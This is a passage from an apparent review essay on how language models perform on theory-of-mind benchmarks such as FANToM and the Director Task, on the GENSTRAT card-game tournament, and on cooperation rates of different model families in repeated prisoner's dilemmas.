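A benchmark called FANToM applies a similar idea to newer models. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question:

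- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (She doesn't know.) The model answers this once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? The model lists the people, and also answers yes or no for each person.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again gives a list and then answers yes or no for each person.

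All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it gets some of them right and others wrong. Their "All" score therefore counts a set of questions only if the model gets every one right, leaving out the free-form answer. GPT-4 had the best All score in 2023, at 12.3%.

In a June 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People score 87.5%. The improvement since 2023 is too large to dismiss, although the rerun used a small language model as grader instead of the original grading rules, and some of the newer models may have been trained on the benchmark.

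The human score of 87.5% is uncertain. It comes from computer science students who worked through only 32 sets, and 28 right out of 32 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Researchers also disagree about what the score measures. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, treat it as an average over single questions and think that people score noticeably lower on All. But Kim and colleagues introduced the All score to compare models with people, which supports the rerun's reading of 87.5% as an All score.

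The models made two main kinds of error. Sometimes they treated a person as knowing something that person had not heard. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue has talked about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing the story. At other times the models required too much evidence that a person knew something. When Tatianna described using her own hardships to help others, GPT-5.5 did not treat Cash as knowing this, although Cash was there and heard another listener congratulate her.

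Models did much better when choosing between two options than when listing everyone who knew something, whereas people did about equally well at both. Part of the models' gap arises because a list counts as correct only if every name is right, so a model that is right about each of four people 95% of the time gets only 81% of its lists right. The rest seems to come from the second kind of error, because a model that requires explicit proof leaves people off the list.

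Some of the answers marked wrong are correct. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The model was asked whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The answer key has no, because Nina was not there for the explanation. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to take her for Elena. If anything, the model's answer shows more attention to what Collin believes. Kim and colleagues had an early language model write the conversations, so slips like this are unsurprising. They removed about 8.6% of the question sets after paid checkers found faults in them, and that check covered the answers to the two-option questions. Nobody has counted how many of the remaining failures are due to faulty items, so the true gap between GPT-5.5 and people could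 be smaller than 20 points.

### Bookkeeping or belief

Yi and colleagues argue that most tests like FANToM require a model to follow a chain of events, each of which changes a few facts about where something is, who is present, or who saw or heard what. A model can fail because it misreads an event, loses track as the events add up, or tracks the events correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about someone's mind.

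In one experiment, GPT-4o shared the work with a program. GPT-4o first translated a story into a starting situation and a list of simple actions, such as "open", "grab" or "tell". The program then carried out the actions under fixed rules, rejecting any that were impossible, and recorded the situation after each one. GPT-4o then used this record to answer the question. On a test about people searching a household, GPT-4o scored 61% when it reasoned step by step without help, 77% with only the list of actions, and 88% with the full record. People score about 83%. On a test with several people acting and talking, GPT-4o scored 42%, 80% and 89% under the same three conditions, and people score 94%.

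So most of GPT-4o's trouble with these tests was in keeping the record. Whether that supports crediting the model with theory of mind depends on how the term is defined. The program's rules cover who sees an object and who hears a remark, and working that out is what a false-belief task is supposed to measure. A researcher who defines theory of mind as tracking what others know could reply that the program supplied the ability. Muchovej and colleagues care about how beliefs and wants produce actions, so they treat the record only as input to that reasoning.

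Yi and colleagues read 40 of the failures that remained after the program had done its part and judged that 27 were mistakes about beliefs or goals, which would be roughly 8% of all questions. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips, whereas a person would normally infer that she had not. GPT-4o also did worst on this kind of inference, from an action to a want, in the film festival scenario. Yi and colleagues also think that a record of events cannot fix the inconsistency that FANToM's All score measures.

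### Good on one test and poor on the next

If a model had one general understanding of minds, it should do about equally well on tests that are about equally hard for people. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice versions of 46 tasks, most of them from psychology. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80% overall. On emotions, wants and non-literal speech, most models scored high, often between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

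GPT-5.1 shows the same pattern in a milder form. It scored 96% on stories in which someone hides an emotion, but 62% on the See-Know Task, which asks whether a person knows about something they have or haven't seen. Children master the See-Know Task early and the hidden-emotion stories late. Tong and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. Plenty of fiction and advice columns explain hidden feelings, but very little text explains that people don't know what is in a box they haven't looked into.

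However, the result depends on some doubtful choices. The instructions told the models not to reason, so the scores reflect immediate answers. The group of 22 includes several small models from 2023, which lower the medians. The questions about perception come from only two of the 46 tasks, and for one of these the researchers made most of the items by swapping nouns in five examples. GPT-5.1 wrote drafts for most of the other tasks. Human reviewers judged 28% of the drafts for one task and 24% for another defective, and the team corrected or discarded them. A few faulty items may remain, but they are unlikely to explain one model's 34-point gap between two tasks.

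*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine newer models on two tests that use pictures. In the Director Task, the model sees three blocks on a table and a partition that hides one of them from a "director" on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block and that block is hidden from the director, the model should choose the medium one, the largest the director can see. The other test uses short silent cartoons of two triangles, in some of which one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other. The model sees 16 numbered frames and describes what happens, and three other language models grade how much intention the description attributes to the triangles, from 0 to 5. Typical adults average 4.3.

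| Model | Names the blocks the director sees (of 12) | Picks the right block (of 12) | Picks the right block after first saying what the director sees (of 12) | Intention score for the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.9 |
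| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro was perfect on the Director Task, but seven of the other eight models never picked the right block when they had to answer immediately. All seven models in a control test picked the right block every time without the partition, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to typical adults on the triangles test but was among the seven with no correct choices on the Director Task. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always correctly identified what the director could see but almost never used this to choose a block.

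Zhang and colleagues conclude that no model was closest to typical adults on both tests. The scores in the table are better evidence than that conclusion, which relies on an odd measure. For the Director Task, they compare the gap between the score for naming what the director sees and the score for picking the right block. Typical adults have a gap of about 44 points. Kimi K2.6 therefore counts as very close to typical adults although it never picked the right block, and Gemini 3.0 Pro counts as further away because it made no mistakes and so had no gap.

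On the triangles test, all nine models scored closer to the published average for a group of autistic adults than to the average for typical adults. Zhang and colleagues intend this comparison as descriptive, not as a diagnosis. It is also rough, because the people behind the human averages watched the films and had their answers graded by humans. A control experiment gives stronger evidence: when the researchers reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the scores hardly changed. Coaxing someone out of a room looks different backwards, so these models were probably responding more to the general look of the scene than to what the triangles did.

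### Whether people are more consistent

People's scores are uneven too. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in several parts with questions along the way, and counts a story only if every answer is right, much as FANToM does. People got 100% of the stories about wants right, but only 25% of those that combine wants with beliefs about beliefs, such as one in which a boy misunderstands which toy his mother thinks he asked for. Overall, people scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93%. The human percentages for some categories seem to rest on very few answers, but they are enough to show that a strict score does not automatically favour people. Opus was also inconsistent on the stories where people scored 25%. It scored 57% from the text alone and 29% when pictures accompanied the same text, although the pictures added nothing it needed.

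Adults also sometimes fail to use what they know about other minds, which explains the 44-point gap in the Director Task. In an earlier experiment with real objects, which Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for the object that only they could see 24% of the time, and young children did so 52% of the time. Nobody takes these errors as evidence that adults lack a theory of mind, so a model that fails to use what it knows does not necessarily lack the knowledge.

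The Director Task supports this reply for several models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct choices, and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, when the researchers first asked them what the director could see. These models evidently could work out the director's view and connect it to the request, but did not do so unprompted. GPT-5.4, however, never picked the right block. It named the visible blocks correctly in 10 of 12 scenes when that was the only question, but in only 3 of 12 when the same question was the first of two steps. Its answers depended so much on whether a second step followed that it is hard to say what the model knows.

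The comparison with people is limited, though, because adults only occasionally reach for the wrong block. When the nine models had to answer immediately, together they chose the block that only they could see 78% of the time, which is a systematic tendency to answer from their own point of view. Someone can have a causal theory of minds and occasionally fail to use it. A model that ignores the other person's view nearly every time, and uses it only when a question points to it, has at most the parts of such a theory without the habit of applying them.

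Giving recent thinking models the consistency test that GPT-4o failed could settle more of this dispute than further accuracy scores would. If one of them gave explanations consistent with its own predictions, in settings it had never seen, sceptics who define theory of mind as a causal model would have few objections left.

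## The case that strategic skill is one general ability that grows with newer models

Much of the dispute over theory of mind is about how models reach their answers. Researchers can score a game without settling that question, because they only need to count the chips each player won or lost. Some researchers think these scores reflect a single general ability that makes a model better at many strategic games and that is stronger in newer models.

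Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. A model could therefore play many games well without its skill being general. Strategic skill is general in this sense if the models that do well in one game also do well in others. The best evidence on whether they do comes from GENSTRAT, which first appeared in May 2026 with nine models. Shadarevian and colleagues have since added three models that played in September, along with several tests on other kinds of games.

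### Why fixed games are a poor test

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim (a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 made no mistakes at Nim and almost none at tic-tac-toe, so their results on those two games can't be used to rank them.

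*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) notes that most two-player game benchmarks use familiar games, which also appear in training data. Disguising the game doesn't reliably help. Rada and Lisý turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15. Three of the smaller models named tic-tac-toe in over 90% of their reasoning summaries.

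When Rada and Lisý also added 5 to every number, one of these models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, named the game in only 26% of its summaries but still chose an optimal move 99% of the time, so it evidently wasn't just recalling positions. Its play in the ordinary game could not have shown this.

A handful of games is also a small sample. When Shadarevian and colleagues recalculated their ranking from random sets of five games, it was usually close to the ranking from all 50, with a typical rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). But in the worst 5% of sets, the correlation was 0.68 or lower.

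### How the generator makes a game

The GENSTRAT generator builds two-player card games by picking a deck, a hand size, a sequence of phases (such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at hidden cards) and the conditions that decide which phases take place. A whole number, the seed, determines each game, so anyone can recreate an old game or generate one that no model has seen. The games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Shadarevian and colleagues tested each game with random players and rejected those that were too long, favoured one seat too much or had branches that the players rarely reached. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

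Game 4643, which has a round of Press, Hold or Bluff, uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and receives three cards. Certain hands let a player secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice, the player in the first seat, gets this look if her cards are all the same suit. In the first round of betting, players may bet any number of their chips. If the game reaches a second round, each player may first peek at a card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. Both players then draw another card and may bet one chip. The higher total wins the pot, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3, so a king is worth no more than a ten.

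Counting the cards shows that the peek is useless. After both players have drawn, they hold all eight cards between them, so each knows the other's hand before the second round of betting. Noticing this requires careful reading of a long rulebook, but no reasoning about what the opponent is thinking.

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game by five measures of complexity, which they calculate by simulation without any language model:

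- State space is the number of different situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how far the best action depends on things the player doesn't know yet, such as later moves and hidden cards.
- Opponent dependence is how much the comparison between a player's actions changes from one opponent to another.
- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing something close to the best action, such as a slightly different bet.
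- Information is how much a player would lose by ignoring their own cards.

Temporal contingency separated the models most. It rises when a lot depends on hidden cards, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a game requires planning. A one-move game in which the player bets on a coin that has already landed out of sight would get the highest possible score.

### The tournament and its ratings

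Twelve models played 40,412 matches on the 50 games. Not every pair met. GPT-6 Astra, for example, played only GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. To allow for differences in opponents, Shadarevian and colleagues fitted all the ratings together:

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the first player's chips minus the second player's at the end of a match, α<sub>i</sub> and α<sub>j</sub> are the two models' ratings, and ε is whatever the ratings leave unexplained, including the luck of the cards. The ratings add up to zero, so a model rated 0 is average for this group. The difference between two models' ratings is the expected average margin, in chips, when they play each other. GPT-6 Astra (+0.72) should finish 3.28 chips ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (−2.56). In their actual matches, it finished 3.20 ahead.

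| Model | All 50 games | Easiest 16 | Hardest 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | −0.03 | +1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.21 | +1.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.25 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.29 | +0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.23 | +0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.28 | +0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
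| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.08 | −0.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −1.32 | −3.68 |

The order of the top four means little, since less than a tenth of a chip separates them. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted the ratings without Llama, the 95% intervals for the four all overlapped. GPT-6 Astra's ran from +0.30 to +0.70 and GPT-5.4's from +0.32 to +0.50. The ratings do support three tiers: the first six models, the next three and the last three. These tiers stayed the same no matter which single game they dropped.

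"Easiest" and "hardest" are based on a combination of the five measures, weighted by how strongly each separates the models. Because the weights come from the results, they could exaggerate the spread between models on hard games. But when the researchers learned the weights on half of the games and applied them to the other half, the spread was nearly as wide. Hard games also tend to have larger stakes, which explains a good part of the wider spread but not all of it.

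The ranking also depends on whether models are ranked by wins or by chips. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.77, because some models win often but by small amounts. Ranking by chips is fairer because the models were told to maximise chips.

### Evidence for one ability

If some models were good at bluffing and others at planning, they would do well on different games. Shadarevian and colleagues used factor analysis to look for such patterns. They first subtracted each model's average score to remove differences in overall strength, leaving only how much better or worse than usual the model did on each game. One shared pattern accounted for 38% of the remaining variation, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 33%. A second pattern accounted for 16%, which chance could easily have produced.

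The shared pattern closely follows temporal contingency: the gap between strong and weak models is wider on games with high temporal contingency. This suggests that the games differ mainly in how much they reward one ability, rather than in which ability they reward. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis of 50 games could miss weaker patterns.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a similar analysis of general benchmarks, found that one component captures about half of the variance. That figure is not comparable to the 38%, because it includes the differences in overall strength that Shadarevian and colleagues removed. Epoch AI also found a weaker second component that mostly separates Claude models from the others and is associated with being strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. GENSTRAT found no clear second pattern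 of this kind.

The results of a factor analysis depend on which models and tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies of language models, one of which found three factors and the other only one. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, is by far the weakest player in GENSTRAT and could have raised the correlations there, but the shared pattern still accounted for 39% of the variation without it.

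Even a strong general factor could have two explanations. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs many tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained for would help distinguish the two.

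Shadarevian and colleagues ran three tests of roughly this kind:

- They drew ten new games from the same generator and fixed their predictions before any model played. The actual ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the predicted one.
- On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.
- They also built six games outside the betting-game generator. Three are card games, and the others are a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which two firms compete over many rounds, and a negotiation over a contract. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game alone, and 0.95 for the six combined.

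In the combined ranking of the six games, GPT-5.4 dropped from second place to fourth among the ten models that played, and Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 swapped places. Otherwise the models kept the same order. The market and the negotiation are the furthest from the original games because they are not zero-sum. In the negotiation, the ranking predicted how much a model earned for itself (0.82) better than how much the two sides gained together (0.54). Stronger models were better at claiming a larger share and, to a lesser extent, at finding deals that suited both sides.

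These results might only mean that better models are better at everything. To check, Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The GENSTRAT ranking still predicted the ranking on the six new games, with a partial correlation of 0.90. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because the test included only ten models. The version of the test they had fixed in advance used only the three new games finished by then and gave a partial correlation of 0.98.

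This shows that the skill isn't just whatever makes people prefer a chatbot. But it might still be mostly general reasoning, such as following long rules and calculating probabilities, because chat votes measure reasoning only roughly. Controlling for mathematics or coding scores would test that possibility more strictly.

The models' individual moves also fit the idea of one ability. Shadarevian and colleagues compared answers in 25,489 situations where at least two models had received identical text. Models of similar strength agreed more often than other pairs, even after controlling for developer. Models from the same developer agreed no more often than others. This counts against each developer's models sharing a strong style in these games, though the games are zero-sum and leave no room for forgiveness or generosity.

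### Where one rating falls short

Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the gap between two models changes from game to game, which it would not do if one rating explained everything. With Llama left out, the variation from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular games was about two thirds as large as the variation in overall strength. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.31, so the game-specific variation could be small or could exceed the variation in overall strength. Part of it arises because gaps between models widen on hard games, which is compatible with one ability.

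Claude Fable 5.1 fits this pattern less well. It placed first on the new board game and third on both the market and the negotiation, but between sixth and eighth on the three card games. On the original 50 games, it scored no higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it had the highest LMArena score of all the models tested. When Llama is left out of the fit, Fable's rating could be anywhere from +0.00 to +0.39, and Sonnet's from +0.07 to +0.29, so Fable could be clearly better than Sonnet or slightly worse. In direct matches, Sonnet finished ahead by 0.08 chips, an insignificant difference.

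The evidence that newer models are better is stronger when the models were released further apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about half a chip ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has a higher rating than GPT-5.4, but when the two played each other, the average margin was only 0.02 chips.

A consistent ranking of models also doesn't show that any of them plays well. In Connect Four, Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games against a program that chooses moves by simulating thousands of random continuations. The models lost all 30 games, after making about ten moves on average, although with perfect play each side makes at least 20. All three failed alike, so the result doesn't contradict a general ability, but a high rating in card games doesn't mean that a model can see threats coming on a board.

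Few other tests could confirm or refute that strategic skill is one general ability. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated models on four very different games, but after they removed invalid answers, their data could not show whether the four skills are correlated.

### Play against exact equilibria

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games, all but one of them exactly, to measure how well the models play in absolute terms and not just against each other. Most of the other games are too large to solve on one machine. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average when each player plays both seats. Of the ten models that played against these strategies, the strongest broke even and the three weakest lost nearly a chip per deal.

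The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament by regret, which is the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best action if both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99% of the time, and at least 98.6% of the time on the hardest third of the solved games, where most of the other leading models dropped to between 87% and 95%.

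This is better evidence of progress than the tournament. In easy games, nearly all of the leading models play well enough that a more accurate one wins few extra chips from the others. Weaker models tend to make more basic mistakes, and calling a bet with a weak hand loses them the most chips.

Even GPT-6 Astra doesn't play a complete equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium sometimes requires a player to choose at random, for example to bluff with a certain probability. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. Always giving the same answer loses nothing until an opponent notices. Against an opponent who fully exploited this habit, GPT-6 Astra would lose about 0.02 chips per deal, and the three weakest models would lose 0.13 on average.

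### More thinking and known opponents

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether more thinking helps by having four models play the same deals against the same opponents at low and high effort. All four did better at high effort, gaining 0.53 chips per deal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear, and it comes from three games. The results suggest that extra thinking helps somewhat, but they can't show which models benefit most.

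Another experiment replaced the opponent with a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 4 had written. In some matches the model received the program and a plain-language description of it. In others it received only the rulebook. Knowing the program was worth 0.72 chips per deal on average. In five of the solved games, the researchers could also place each model's play on a scale from 0, the worst possible response to the program, to 1, the best response:

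| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Luck can push scores slightly above 1 because the models played a limited number of deals. Once they knew the opponent's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found essentially the best response, while Llama's play was no closer to it than before. Each match was still a single deal, so the lower scores with hidden programs don't show that GPT-5.4 or Sonnet is bad at reading opponents.

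### Why reasoning about the opponent did not pay

Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning behind 9,778 moves, with separate scores for reasoning about the opponent, reasoning about the player's own cards, and planning. More planning went with larger margins in games high in temporal contingency, and more reasoning about the player's own cards went with larger margins in games where those cards matter most. Reasoning about the opponent had no measurable benefit, even in games high in opponent dependence. Three other models gave the same overall result when they graded a smaller set of the same traces. These are only correlations, since a player may write more about their cards when the cards are decisive.

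In these games, a player gains little from knowing the opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by choosing the best action against a particular simulated opponent rather than the best action against simulated opponents in general. The average gain in every game was at most about 5% of the typical swing in chips. Knowing a program's strategy in the other experiment was worth much more, possibly because the simulated opponents followed randomly generated strategies, which probably have fewer regular weaknesses than the programs.

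The models also have no memory between deals, so they can't learn from an opponent's earlier play. Game 4968 has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The holder of the queen must decide whether to call a bet without knowing whether the other player has the king or is bluffing with the jack. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out in its reasoning trace and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with the queen every time. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff, and its rating on this game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall.

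GPT-5.4 also worked out the equilibrium but folded when it held the queen. This happened to be right because the models it faced almost never bluffed, whereas GPT-6 Astra's assumption about its opponent was wrong for Llama. Neither model could learn from earlier deals how its opponent played, while a person who lost several bluffs to the same opponent would soon stop bluffing.

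## The case that model families differ in strategic character

GENSTRAT's betting games showed no sign of a style shared within model families, but they gave models no chance to show generosity or trust. Studies of games in which both sides can gain have found large differences between models. Some of these researchers argue that models of similar skill play differently because their developers trained them differently. To support this view, they need to show that the models differ in disposition and not just in skill, and that the differences are consistent across each developer's models.

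### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, played over many rounds with the same partner. In each cell, the first number is player A's points and the second is player B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A harsher strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

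If both players know that the game lasts ten rounds, an argument called backward induction implies that they will never cooperate. Nothing follows round 10, so defecting earns more points in that round whatever the other player does. Since both will defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 can't earn any goodwill, so defecting is better there too. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round. The players end up with 10 points each, when they could have had 30 by always cooperating.

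The argument assumes that both players reason this way and expect each other to. Against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points over ten rounds, one who always cooperates earns 30, and one who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32.

When the game ends at random, there is no known last round to reason back from. If each round has a probability *p* of being the last and the opponent plays grim trigger, always cooperating earns 3/*p* points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 10% chance of ending, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. With a 75% chance, defecting earns more, 5.3 points to 4. The two strategies earn the same when *p* is one half.

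### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with random endings. In six of them, one OpenAI model and one Google model competed against ten ready-made strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the strategies with higher average scores received more copies. The prompt included the payoffs, the chance of ending, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise total score.

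When the chance of the game ending was 10% or 25%, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated in more than three quarters of their moves. At 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini's copies ended up with 16 of the 24 places, and GPT-4o mini's with none. This outcome exaggerates the difference in their scores, because the rules for making copies amplified small advantages. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17.

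To describe how a model plays, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They call these four rates its strategic fingerprint. In the last tournament, which added Claude 3 Haiku and had a 10% chance of ending, the fingerprints were:

| Cooperates after... | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
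| both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| it cooperated and the other defected | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| it defected and the other cooperated | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The three models hardly differed while both sides cooperated. After either side defected, Claude usually tried to restore cooperation and Gemini rarely did.

The rates depend on the opponents, though. In an earlier tournament with the same chance of ending but mostly simple programs as opponents, GPT-4o mini forgave a defection 16% of the time instead of 47%, and Gemini 3% instead of 9%. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving both times, and the OpenAI model cooperated more than the Google model in all seven tournaments, so the order of the models is more stable than their exact rates. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. They also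 tested only one or two models per developer, which is too few to show that a whole family plays alike.

### Twenty-five models compared

In April 2026, Affonso published a much larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 well-known games, in 51,906 trials. The options had neutral names such as J and F, and the prompt stated the number of rounds, usually ten, so backward induction applies.

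The models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in games where players gain by coordinating, and between 0.54 and 0.90 on tests of strategic depth, such as "guess two thirds of the average". The standard deviation was 6% of the mean for coordination and 11% for depth. Cooperation rates varied much more, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Averaged over ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that strategic competence has become similar across models, while cooperation depends on how each developer trains its models.

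The near agreement on competence is less impressive than it sounds. Several of these are textbook games with textbook answers, and GENSTRAT's unfamiliar games separated strong models from weak ones clearly. But the differences in cooperation are too large to be noise, and they show up in the details of play as well:

| Model | Cooperation overall | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
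|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of its games up to round 9 and in none of them in round 10, the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, but it mostly kept cooperating in round 10, and its explanations for that round still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led Claude to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that these models may not apply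 backward induction.

Affonso also calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, ahead of a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. This claim is based on comparing averages and ranges, not on a formal test. The published rates imply that the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the evidence for a general effect of the developer is modest.

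The case that model families differ in strategic character is strongest for Anthropic. Its four most capable models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-4o Mini. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' explanations and found that Claude models resembled each other closely, while OpenAI's models resembled other developers' models more than they resembled each other.

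The 1.5% and 71.5% figures also come from one of the smallest models and one of the largest, and the two faced different opponents. The nine most capable models played only against fixed programs, with a single trial for each combination, while the other 16 also played each other. It is fairer to compare only the nine, and among them Claude is still clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (56%), GPT-5.4 (48%) and GPT-5.3 (23%).

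### Reversals between generations

Cooperation was not a stable family trait in either OpenAI's smaller models or Google's Flash models. OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. OpenAI's models were initially more cooperative than Google's, but the order had reversed two generations later.

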